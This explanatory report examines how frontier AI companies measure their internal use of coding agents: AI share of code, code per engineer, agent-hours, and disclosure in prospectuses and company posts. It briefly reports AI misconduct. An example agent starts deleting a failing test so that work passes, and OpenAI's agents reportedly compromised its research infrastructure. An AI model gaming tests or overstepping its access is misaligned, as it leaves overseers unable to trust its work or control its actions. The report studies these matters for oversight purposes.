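# How frontier AI companies use their own coding and research agents, and how this compares with projected AI workforces

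## What counts as internal use, and where the figures come from

Frontier AI companies are the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it) and Google. These companies sell access to their models and also use them internally. Their engineers give the models coding tasks, and their researchers use them to set up and monitor experiments. Since 2024, the companies have published figures on how much of this work the models do.

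Some forecasts of AI development depend on these figures. In scenarios such as AI 2027, a narrative timeline of the coming years that a group of forecasters published in 2025, a leading company runs a very large AI workforce on its own computers, which speeds up the building of its successor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a workforce might be large: copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel and around the clock, as long as there is computing power to run them.

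### One task, from request to merge

A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps, working towards a goal set by a person or another agent. It consists of a language model and an ordinary program that carries out the commands the model writes.

Suppose a researcher wants the script that tests new models to record how long each answer takes. She opens a session, which is one continuous stretch of work with an agent, and types her request. The program passes her request to the model as tokens, the short pieces of text (a word or part of one) that language models read and write. Companies usually charge by the token. The model writes a command to search the code. The program runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model uses it to write the next command. This loop may repeat dozens of times. Along the way, the agent edits two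 files and starts a subagent, a second agent with its own instructions, to write some tests. One test fails, and the agent begins to delete it. The researcher sees this and tells the agent to fix the code instead (an intervention), and the tests then pass.

The agent then submits the change for review. Automatic checks run, a colleague or another agent reads the edited lines, and someone approves them. The change counts as merged code only once it enters the company's shared codebase. If the researcher had discarded the work, the agent would have used the same tokens and running time but produced no merged code.

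The published measures cover different parts of this path. Token spending covers everything the agents read and wrote, including the work on the test that failed. Running time is the sum of each agent's time. If the main agent ran for forty minutes and the subagent for twenty of those, the total is one agent-hour, although only forty minutes passed. Eight agent-hours make an agent-workday, the unit in which OpenAI compares its agents with its staff. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, warned that the unit measures total running time and not the output of an equivalent number of people. The AI share of code is the fraction of new code that the company attributes to an AI system. It covers only the end of the path, so it would be the same whether the researcher had intervened once or thirty times.

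### The edges of internal use

Internal use means a company's own staff and systems running its models for the company's work. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* explains that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay according to how much they use the models. Internal use brings in no such payments, so a company that wants to put a value on it has to assume a price. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have used the list price they show customers. That price includes a margin, so it overstates what the use costs the company.

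Internal figures may also reflect models that outsiders cannot yet try. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that researchers often start using new models in their work before the public release.

Running a model is also different from training it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the model leaves them unchanged, so the agent in the example learned nothing lasting from its afternoon's work. The distinction is less clear in practice, because one form of training, reinforcement learning, involves running many copies of the model. The copies attempt a great many tasks, and the training program adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. These copies are doing exercises, so they don't belong in a count of an AI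 workforce.

Using one model to grade another's output is a harder case. Toner and colleagues describe companies doing this at massive scale to filter training data and mark solutions to problems. It counts as internal use under the definition above because the company is running a model for its own work, but no researcher opens a session to do it, so figures on coding agents presumably miss most of it.

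It also matters whose use a company counts. OpenAI's main publication on the subject, *Research acceleration* (2026), uses "researcher" to mean any member of the company's research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Anthropic has credited Claude with helping its sales and operations teams as well as its engineers. A salesperson's use of Claude is internal use, but it is not AI R&D automation, which Toner and colleagues define as any use of AI that accelerates the scientific and engineering work of making AI systems more capable. The scenarios are about that narrower activity, which a company-wide total will overstate by an unknown amount.

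### From completing lines to starting other agents

Until 2024 the usual tool was code completion. A programmer typed, the model proposed the rest of the line or function, and the programmer accepted it or kept typing. The share of code that came from accepted suggestions was a natural thing to measure.

Supervised agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex came into wide use in 2025. A person now described a task and watched the agent attempt it. Toner and colleagues' report on the CSET workshop held that July includes anecdotes from this stage. One successful machine learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company was using internal tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which future models train, which was far more than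 he could have made by himself. The report also quotes Anthropic on its security engineers, who gave Claude Code the error traces from an incident and resolved problems in a third of the 10 to 15 minutes that reading had taken before. In all of these cases a person chose the task and used the result.

By 2026 the agents were running for longer, several at a time, and starting subagents. According to OpenAI, its median researcher by agent usage made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year. By mid-August the median researcher was using them every day, and researchers often had several sessions open at once. The software developer Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI was like pretty much everyone else in this respect. Once agents write most of the code, the older measure, their share of the code, can't rise much further even if they do much more work, so running time and token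 spending become more informative.

### What stands behind a published figure

Almost every figure on internal use comes from the company it describes, and how reliable it is depends a good deal on where the company published it.

Google's figures on code have mostly come from quarterly earnings calls, where executives speak to investors. Chan and colleagues, for example, rely on Google's parent company, Alphabet, for the statement that AI generates half of Google's new code. Executives are answerable under securities law for false statements on these calls, but they don't explain what counted as new code or how anyone decided that AI had generated it.

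Company posts have more detail but less legal weight. The most detailed is OpenAI's post of 6 September 2026, which Fortune (2026) called unusually granular, noting that it appeared under the company's name with no individual author. In an appendix, OpenAI acknowledged that its counts cover most but not all use of coding agents, and that it is still learning how to measure such work. An AI classifier decided whether agents had succeeded at their tasks, and OpenAI left the uncertain cases out of the results. Outsiders cannot rerun any of this, and OpenAI chose which charts to publish. However, it included several remarks that weaken its own case, which suggests it was not only trying to impress. It wrote that data on the amount of code is easy to gather but hard to interpret, and that overall research progress probably won't keep pace with the figures in the post.

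System cards are the documents that companies publish with new models to describe their tests and risks. Some include surveys in which staff estimate how much the model speeds up their work. Companies have some incentive to keep these estimates low. Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety policies that require stricter safeguards when a model crosses a threshold for greatly accelerating AI research, so a high estimate could lead to extra costs.

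Anthropic's stock-market prospectus is the document subject to the strictest legal requirements. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on a Form S-1. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and an amended version followed on 2 November. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* drew on an amended filing for figures on Claude's share of code contributions and on the value of internal use at customer prices.

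These figures carry weight because of Section 11 of the Securities Act, titled *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* in the U.S. Code. If a registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect, or left out a material fact needed to keep it from misleading, people who bought the shares may sue everyone who signed it and every director, unless the buyer already knew of the error. The public text of 26 October was still preliminary, and its cover warned that the information was incomplete and might change. But the offering went ahead and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so a great many buyers could now bring such a claim.

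This is a real deterrent to making numbers up, but no regulator has vouched for the figures. Anthropic had to state on the cover of its prospectus that neither the SEC nor any other regulatory body had judged the document's accuracy or adequacy. SEC staff do review drafts, and according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* they may ask a company to substantiate its business claims, but this review is less thorough than an audit. Auditors give an opinion on the financial statements, which don't include counts of code contributions.

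The law also treats facts and opinions differently. The figure for Claude's share of code contributions in a given month is a statement of fact, and Anthropic could be liable if it was false and material. The claim that matters most for the scenarios is worded as an opinion. In the passage that Rai quotes, Anthropic wrote, "We believe the compute we devote to internal usage compounds these gains," and added that this continuously accelerates its development. A company is not liable for an opinion just because it turns out to be wrong, although it may be liable for omitting facts that would undercut what a reasonable investor takes from it. So the prospectus is good evidence that Anthropic counted what it claims to have counted, but much weaker evidence that internal use speeds up AI progress.

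Anthropic also had shares to sell. Alongside figures on code and revenue per employee, Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* observed that the company wants to pitch itself as a model of a highly productive organisation. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, cited the company's internal share of code as validation in its case for Claude Code, a product with billions of dollars in annual revenue. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) read the core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI. If so, a high figure for internal use advertises both the product and the plan. These motives don't make the figures false, but they do give a company reasons to count the most flattering unit or compare with the most flattering earlier year, which it can do without saying anything untrue.

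### Calls for better measurement

Toner and colleagues concluded that access to evidence about automated AI research is "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies." They held a closed workshop, lasting a day and a half, with people from frontier companies, government, academia and civil society. Private conversations there and elsewhere partly corroborated the public claims, confirming that internal use was "real and widespread" and more than marketing. This evidence supports the claim that use is heavy, but not any particular figure, and it predates the long-running agents of 2026. Toner and colleagues were more cautious about productivity, and cited a study in which AI tools had slowed some developers down.

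The participants doubted that more data would settle the larger argument between those of them who expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and those who expected a plateau. The two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so each could fit the same new figures into its own view. Toner and colleagues still wanted the figures collected, and noted that the early transparency laws on frontier AI do not focus on this kind of indicator.

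Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, drew up a list of what to collect. To track the extent of automation they propose, among other things:

- how researchers divide their time
- how many researchers the company employs
- how it distributes its computing power among uses
- what share of research spending goes on capital as opposed to labour
- how far it uses AI in high-stakes decisions
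- which actions its AI systems have permission to take

Chan and colleagues don't include the AI share of code or a count of agent-hours among their measures of extent, although both feature prominently in what companies publish. The measures they do propose are more closely tied to whether AI is replacing human labour in research, since a company whose agents did the work of thousands of people should eventually show it in its spending and hiring. Other measures concern oversight, such as incidents in which an AI system subverts the research process, and retrospective studies of how well human review worked. Chan and colleagues rate those studies as the most laborious of the oversight measures, and headcount, computing power and capital share as relatively straightforward. They recommend reading several measures together because they don't trust any single one. For example, a rise in both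 AI use in high-stakes decisions and defects in AI-generated work would be more worrying than a rise in either alone.

In its September post, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. It did not say in the post which measures a law should name, and without common definitions each company could keep choosing its own unit. OpenAI has promised to keep publishing in the meantime, as far as security and proprietary information allow. But Chan and colleagues think some of the figures are too sensitive to publish, and would have governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals.

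## The share and amount of code written by AI

Executives quote the AI share of code more readily than any other measure of internal use. In *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, a May 2026 article for the technology site TechSpot, Thubron likened the announcements to a fight over bragging rights. The percentages are not directly comparable because companies count different things. Some count the suggestions that programmers accept, others count merged lines, and Anthropic in its prospectus counted "contributions" without defining the word.

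### The published shares

Google has reported the longest series of figures for the share of its new code that AI generates: 25% in October 2024, 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), a paper almost entirely by Google engineers, describes the latest figure as code "written or drafted by AI". That wording would presumably include drafts that engineers later rewrote. The series also spans the change from code completion to agents, and it is unclear whether Google used the same counting method throughout.

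Anthropic has given two company figures, and its leaders have made several looser remarks. *When AI builds itself*, a post Anthropic published in June 2026, puts Claude's share of merged code in the low single digits before Claude Code first came out in February 2025, and at more than 80% in May 2026. The company's prospectus, as reported by Rai, puts Claude's share of contributions to the codebase at more than 90% in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2025 that Claude was writing about 90% of the code for most teams. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026). The finance chief, Krishna Rao, said "90%-plus" on a podcast that spring. The speakers must have been referring to different things, because the share surely did not reach 100% in January and then drop towards 80% by May,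 as these statements would imply if read in date order.

The only source for OpenAI is a remark by an employee who runs Roon, a popular pseudonymous account on X. Fortune used it to extend the claim of 100% to OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that software wrote between 20% and 30% of the code in the company's repositories and some of its projects. If he meant this literally, the figure is a share of all the code stored there, including code from many years ago. AI would have to write far more code to reach 25% of that than to reach 25% of one month's new code. Thubron collected figures from about a dozen companies but had none for Meta.

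| Company | Date | AI share | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | 25% | New code |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code, "written or drafted" |
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | About 90% | Code in "most teams" (Amodei) |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" | Unspecified (Cherny) |
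| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions" to the codebase |
| OpenAI | January 2026 | About 100% | Unspecified (one employee) |
| Microsoft | Undated | 20–30% | Code in repositories and some projects |

### How the unit changes the share

A made-up week of work shows how much the counts can differ. Suppose an agent drafts 400 lines for a product, and the engineer accepts them all but deletes 100 before merging. She types 60 lines herself, and an ordinary program that generates routine code from a template adds another 40. She merges the resulting 400 lines in ten changes. All ten contain some of the agent's lines, and the agent wrote everything in six of them. The agent also writes 600 lines of scripts, which she runs once to plot some results and never merges.

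| What the company counts | AI | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted lines, out of accepted and typed lines | 400 | 460 | 87% |
| Merged lines | 300 | 400 | 75% |
| Merged lines, without the template code | 300 | 360 | 83% |
| All code she used, including scripts | 900 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Changes that contain any AI-written lines | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Changes that AI wrote entirely | 6 | 10 | 60% |

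All six percentages are accurate descriptions of the same week.

Counting accepted code gives a high AI share because it includes code that developers later delete. Google's Smart Paste, for example, adjusts copied code so that names and imports fit the new location. According to Kini and colleagues, developers accept 45% of its suggestions, and about 58% of the characters it generates remain after 30 minutes. A count of accepted characters would credit all of them to the AI. Smart Paste now accounts for over 1% of all the code Google produces, although much of what it handles is existing code that a developer has copied.

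Anthropic explained in a footnote why its two estimates differ. Its leaders' estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code, while the figure of over 80% covers only lines that reached production and that the company could trace to Claude. Anthropic called the lower figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's work, and because the lines not attributed to Claude include automatically generated code and other material that no human typed.

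The 80% and 90% figures can both be right. If Claude wrote 80% of merged lines and practically all of the scripts, and there were as many lines of script as merged lines, its overall share would be about 90%. That ratio seems believable for a research company, where people write a lot of code to run an experiment once.

The meaning of "contributions" in the prospectus is less clear. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that a contribution could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and that Anthropic did not disclose how much of the code reaches production without human editing. The phrase "contributions to its codebase" suggests merged code, which would exclude most throwaway scripts. If so, Claude's share of merged code rose from over 80% in May to over 90% in September. If a contribution is a whole set of changes, the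 share might already have been above 90% in May.

### The forecast of 90%

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September at the latest. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that he also expected AI to write all code for software engineers within a year.

That October, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, Amodei said the 90% forecast had come true. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* quotes him as saying that it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. Highload's *90% коду в компанії пише штучний інтелект, але він не замінить розробників*, a Ukrainian report of the same talk, reports that he restated the deadline as six months. He also narrowed the claim from code in general to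 code at Anthropic and some of the companies it works with.

The forecast that AI would write 90% of code was wrong for the software industry as a whole. AI wrote 50% of Google's code that autumn, even though Google builds its own frontier models and gives them to tens of thousands of developers. Companies without those advantages are unlikely to have reached 90%.

The best evidence from the time on merged lines at Anthropic is an outside estimate. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, disputed Amodei's claim soon after he made it. It estimated that AI wrote 90% of merged lines in only a minority of teams, and that the average across the company was closer to 50%. This was a judgement, not a count, but Anthropic's later figure supports it. The company claimed only "more than 80%" of merged lines in May 2026,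 eight months after the deadline and after several stronger models had come out, so a share of 90% in September 2025 is very unlikely.

The forecast is much more accurate if scripts count. Redwood Research guessed that Claude's share of all code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once, was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but added that this is hard to measure and isn't what people normally mean by the lines of code an engineer has written. If AI wrote half of the merged lines and all of the scripts, there would have to be four lines of script for every merged line for its overall share to reach 90%.

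No figure is available for "contributions" in 2025. If "contributions" means merged code, Amodei's 90% forecast had come true at his own company by September 2026, a year after its deadline.

The prediction that AI would write all code was for March 2026. Cherny's account of his own work fits it. He wrote in January that he had not made even small edits by hand for over two months, and that he had shipped 22 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude. For the company as a whole, the figure of over 80% in May could leave nearly a fifth of code not credited to Claude, although Claude or ordinary programs may have written some of it. At Google, AI was writing or drafting 75% of new code in April.

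These percentages don't measure how much of a job an engineer can hand over to AI. Shibu describes an August 2025 survey in which 132 Anthropic engineers reported that they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude. Amodei spoke of 90% two months later. In January 2026, he forecast that AI might be six to twelve months from handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That forecast could prove wrong even if AI wrote 99% of Anthropic's code.

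### Code per engineer

Anthropic also reported, in *When AI builds itself*, that the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day was constant from 2021 to 2024. The number began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose more steeply in 2026 as agents worked for longer on their own. In the second quarter of 2026, "the typical engineer" was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The post's introduction gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which looks like a mistake because output was already rising in 2025.

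Anthropic warned that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It added that it does not reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad code. But people have much less reason to keep code short when they ask an agent to write it than when they type it themselves.

*How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, a report that the company published in the weeks before its share sale, found that commits per engineer rose about 5.1 times between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. A commit is a saved set of changes, which may contain one line or ten thousand. The 5.1 covers only the last five months of the rise that the 8 measures from 2024, and agents were already in heavy use by the start of those months, so the two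 figures are not directly comparable. Two of the report's four authors are economists at Anthropic, and the others are a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management and a data scientist at the software company Atlassian, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

Commits and lines can give very different pictures of the same work, as two of Google's projects show. Kini and colleagues describe ECO, a system that finds and rewrites inefficient code. Its more than 6,400 commits changed just over 25,000 lines, or about four lines each, and save an estimated 500,000 processor cores per quarter. In another project, the customised model moved 5,359 old test files to a newer testing framework. That involved over 149,000 lines, about six times as many as ECO, but users of Google's products would not notice the result. Ranking the two projects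 by lines would put the less important one first.

Commits have also multiplied outside the frontier companies. According to Anthropic, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received roughly one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the 2025 rate. A large rise in commits is therefore no longer unusual, but these figures don't show that other programmers have gained more than Anthropic's, because they aren't per person and GitHub's user base also grew.

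The employment report also tried to isolate the effect of coding agents by comparing the output of 192 engineers who adopted them with that of 74 who did not during the same period. The adopters' output rose sharply after they started. This comparison is better than a company-wide average because it removes the effect of anything that changed for all the engineers at once, such as how the company stores code. But the engineers chose whether to adopt the agents. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the report cautions that people with more ambitious projects may have had more reason to do so. Such people might have produced more code anyway.

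The largest figure, from the prospectus, is that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the three months to 30 September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's workforce also grew over this period, from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300. If the number of engineers grew roughly in proportion, the whole company was adding more than 200 times as much code per day as in 2024.

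### From 8 times to 45 times

The figure of 8 covers April to June 2026, and the figure of 45 covers July to September. If both measure the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, doubling about every five weeks.

Output did not grow that fast at any earlier point in the series. The chart in Anthropic's June post shows output per engineer at about 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. It doubled roughly every fifteen weeks over those two quarters of 2026, and the growth was slowing. A sudden acceleration is still possible, because Anthropic's internal use of Claude grew steeply during 2026, and an engineer who learns to run ten agents instead of two could multiply their output within days.

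The other possibility is that Anthropic changed the measure. In a June post, it attributed the eightfold rise to "the typical engineer", which normally suggests the median, whereas the prospectus figure is an average. A few people who run large numbers of agents would raise the average a great deal without changing the median. If ten engineers each produced one unit of code per day in 2024, and nine now produce 8 units while the tenth produces 378, the median is now 8 and the average is 45. A real gap would probably be spread over more people, but agents do make very uneven output possible. Anthropic's loose wording in June weakens this explanation, because it also wrote in the introduction to the same post that its engineers ship eight times as much code "on average".

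The difference between merged and contributed code could also matter. The total in the prospectus would be higher if Anthropic counted code that engineers had saved to a shared repository but not yet merged into the main product. However, the chart description in the June post refers to "code contributed per person", while the surrounding text discusses merged lines. Anthropic has therefore used the two words for the same thing at least once, which weakens this explanation.

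Anthropic's figure for code per engineer also depends on whose code it counts. Financial Express reports that coding sessions with agents among non-technical employees rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. One sales representative built a dashboard and a sales-tracking system in three to four hours. If the total includes non-technical employees' code but the number of engineers excludes them, output per engineer rises even if the engineers produce no more. Including code from agents that run on a schedule without anyone directing them would have the same effect.

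The commit figures provide a partial check. Commits per engineer rose 5.1 times between December and May, while lines for the typical engineer rose only about 3.2 times between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Commits may have become smaller, and December may be a low starting point because of the holidays. The gap would also be expected if averages were rising faster than the median. If average code volume had kept pace with commits, it would have been about 13 times the 2024 level in May. Output would then have needed to grow about 3.5 times to reach 45 times the 2024 level, instead of more than five times.

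The published descriptions don't make clear whether the difference between Anthropic's two quarterly figures reflects real growth, a change from median to average, or both. Both probably contributed. Until Anthropic publishes the two quarters on one definition, the figures can't reliably be plotted on the same trend line or used to calculate a growth rate.

### Code that Anthropic does not attribute to Claude

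The share and the volume can be checked against each other. Suppose an Anthropic engineer merged 100 lines in some period of 2024, nearly all of them without Claude. The published figures then imply the following for an equally long period in 2026.

| | 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines per engineer | 100 | 800 | 4,500 |
| Claude's share | Low single digits or less | 80% | 90% |
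| Lines attributed to Claude | A few at most | 640 | 4,050 |
| Lines not attributed to Claude | Nearly 100 | 160 | 450 |

People can't have typed all of the unattributed code. They would have been typing 60% more in the second quarter than in 2024, and four and a half times as much as in 2024 in the third, but Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work instead of typing code themselves. One employee it quotes had not written any code for about five months.

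Part of the answer is that the company gave Claude's shares as minimums, "more than" 80% and "more than" 90%, so at most 160 and 450 lines could remain at these volumes. If the remainder was all hand-typed and stayed at 100 lines, Claude's share would have been 87.5% in the second quarter and almost 98% in the third, both of which are compatible with the published figures. The periods also don't match exactly, since the shares are for May and September alone and the volumes are for whole quarters.

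According to Anthropic's footnote, the remainder includes code from Claude that its attribution system missed, automatically generated code, and other material that nobody wrote by hand. The system could miss Claude's work when, for example, an engineer copies an agent's answer into a file or a change goes in under a person's name. Ordinary programs also generate code from templates, update lists of software versions and reformat old files, and engineers may copy in whole libraries that outsiders wrote. If such sources supplied one merged line in five, they would account for all 160 remaining lines in the second quarter, and Claude's measured share could not exceed 80% no matter how little code people wrote.

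Some of the remainder is certainly still human work, but these figures can't show how much. At 4,500 lines per engineer, a 5% attribution error is 225 lines, more than twice what the engineer produced in the entire 2024 period. People now write less code than the uncertainty in the measurement, so a rise in Claude's share from 90% to 95% would be almost no evidence about whether human effort had fallen.

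### Quality

Anthropic judges code by whether it works and whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. As evidence that Claude's code works, Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year ago.

Anthropic relies on the opinions of its staff to judge whether others can build on Claude's code. Many of them believed that this code was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though Anthropic acknowledged that there was no full consensus. A highlighted version of the claim in the same post omits this qualification and states parity as fact. These staff know their codebase well, which gives their opinions some weight. But they also knew which code came from Claude and work for the company that sells it, and Anthropic has not described any blind comparison.

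The employment report has some harder evidence. It tracked what happened to code after it went in, since bad code tends to need correcting or deleting soon afterwards. According to Diario TI, the report found no difference between human code and agents' code on several signals of this kind. The report acknowledges that these signals don't capture every aspect of quality. Code that is hard to understand may cause no trouble until someone needs to change it a year later, and most of the agents' code is not that old. Engineers may also have given the agents easier work, or may be slower to notice faults in code they didn't write.

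Kini and colleagues at Google ran the largest experiment on the survival of AI-written code. They further trained Gemini, Google's general model, on about a trillion tokens of the company's engineering data, including code reviews, bug fixes and records of how developers edit files. In September 2025 they randomly assigned 29,000 developers to either the customised model or the ordinary one, without telling them which they had, and analysed seven working days of use. In most of the work, agents wrote and edited code in the developers' usual programming software.

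The customised model did better on every measure in the published results:

- Developers needed 23% fewer rounds of conversation.
- They accepted about 4.5% more of the lines it proposed.
- They submitted 11% to 14% more changes that used the agent.
- The survival rate of accepted code, meaning the part still present when a developer submitted the finished change, was 16.8% higher.

These are relative differences, and Google did not publish the underlying rates. If 50% of accepted code survived with the ordinary model, about 58% survived with the customised one; an ordinary rate of 80% would imply about 93%. The blinding was also imperfect, because some developers with the ordinary model noticed that it was worse and looked for ways around the experiment.

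The experiment shows that developers keep more of the code written by a model with knowledge of their company's own libraries. It can't show whether AI code is as good as human code, because both groups used AI. The study tracks survival only until submission, so a fault found a month later would not affect the result. Survival is still a more useful measure than the share of code written by AI. Kini and colleagues argue that submission and survival rates better reflect AI's real value now that it writes or drafts over 75% of Google's code.

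The same paper reports stronger results for narrower jobs. Developers moving to the newer testing framework committed about 87% of the AI-generated code unchanged. Over 99.5% of ECO's changes succeeded in production. In another project, the model helped replace 32-bit IDs with 64-bit ones in Google's advertising systems, which were in danger of running out of the old ones. AI wrote 80% of the changes in full, and Google estimates that the work took half as long as it would have by hand. All of these jobs repeat one kind of edit many times, and tests can catch most mistakes. The results are therefore good evidence about maintenance work but little evidence of how well AI designs something new.

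In its post on the 90% claim, Redwood Research argued that a high AI share of code brings a smaller gain than it seems to, because AI lets people easily produce "lots of very low value code". A reader objected that if the count covers only committed code, the quality of what Anthropic commits must have fallen a long way, which the reader doubted. But code can work well and still have little value. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, and Anthropic says the work would not have happened otherwise. The fixes were useful and apparently correct, and they added to the code count, but the company had not previously thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

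## Agent working hours and the number of agents running at once

Measuring running time in agent-hours captures work that counts of code leave out, such as reading logs or watching a training run. But companies differ on what counts as running and what counts as one agent. Anthropic noted in its research on how people use agents that there is no agreed definition of an agent.

### What counts as an hour

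Suppose an engineer opens a session at nine and closes it at five. The agent spends two of the eight hours writing text and running commands, two waiting for her replies, and four idle while she is in meetings. It also starts two subagents, which run for half an hour each. If the company counts open sessions and adds the subagents' time, the total is nine agent-hours. If it counts only active time, the total is three, or two without the subagents. The ratio of agent-hours to the engineer's own eight hours could therefore be anywhere from 0.25 to a little over 1.

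Anthropic's employment report adds up the running time of agents and subagents, including inference (the model producing text) and active tool use, but leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, according to Diario TI. This implies that shorter waits count, in which case the engineer's day has five agent-hours. How waiting time is counted could greatly affect the total, because agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of interactive session time waiting for people, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. OpenAI's September post gives no rule for waiting time.

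Companies also have to choose which agents to include in the ratio. An interactive agent works for one employee, who gives it instructions and reads its answers. An autonomous agent runs without anyone directing it, perhaps on a schedule or because another program started it. Employees can follow only a limited number of sessions, but a company with enough computing power could start a thousand autonomous agents overnight. A ratio that includes autonomous agents can therefore rise much faster than one that leaves them out.

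The human working hours in the ratio are also estimates. OpenAI used a standard eight-hour workday, and Anthropic assumed a 40-hour week. If Anthropic's staff worked 60 hours a week, a published ratio of 6 would fall to 4.

The choice of whose hours to count makes a larger difference. At Anthropic, the ratio for researchers is about three times the company-wide ratio. Inc. Russia reports that non-technical staff there now have personal agents that monitor their email and calendars and turn messages into to-do lists. These agents may well add to a company-wide total, but they would not count toward a ratio for researchers alone.

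### OpenAI's agent-workdays

Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people there worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which Jungco converts to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. If agent and human hours were equal on 1 June, the ratio of agent time to human time doubled every six to seven weeks over the summer, and it grew faster if they became equal later in June.

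On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, which runs programs in isolated environments. It then restored the service with significant extra restrictions. OpenAI has not explained how this affected the count of agent-workdays. The restrictions may have stopped some agents from running, but teams also had to rebuild their workflows and may have used agents to do it.

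It is slightly uncertain whether the published ratio of 3.1 includes subagents. Jungco, relying on the website MLQ, wrote that it does, but OpenAI's post mentions including subagents only when describing a chart of researchers who run several agents at once. The true ratio is probably a little higher than 3.1 because OpenAI's data miss some use of coding agents.

The chart shows a growing number of researchers running four or more agents at the same time. OpenAI counts each person's peak for the day and includes subagents, so a researcher who starts one agent would be counted if that agent ran three subagents at the same time for a few minutes.

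The 3.1 is also an average across the research organisation. The median researcher may have been well below it, because token spending in the organisation is very uneven and agent time probably is as well. The average researcher would have had about three agents running throughout the working day if all the agent time fell within working hours, or about one at any time if agents ran evenly day and night.

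### Anthropic's two ratios

In its employment report, published on 16 October, Anthropic states that the combined hours of autonomous and interactive agents first passed human hours in March 2026 (quoted in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*). The report's August figure covers only interactive agents, which worked six times as many hours as the people who directed them.

The March figure covers all agents, while the August figure leaves out autonomous ones. News reports often treat the two as a single series. Inc. Russia, for example, describes agents overtaking people in March and reaching six to one by August. The August ratio for all agents was presumably higher than that. If all agents together had only just matched human hours in March, the ratio for interactive agents alone was at or below one to one then, and it must have risen at least sixfold in five months,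 doubling every two months or faster.

It is also unclear which people the ratio of 6 covers. The report compares agents with "their human handlers", as quoted in Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*. Diario TI takes this to mean the employees who use agents, while NDTV refers to Anthropic's employees in general. The difference is small if nearly everyone at the company was using agents by August.

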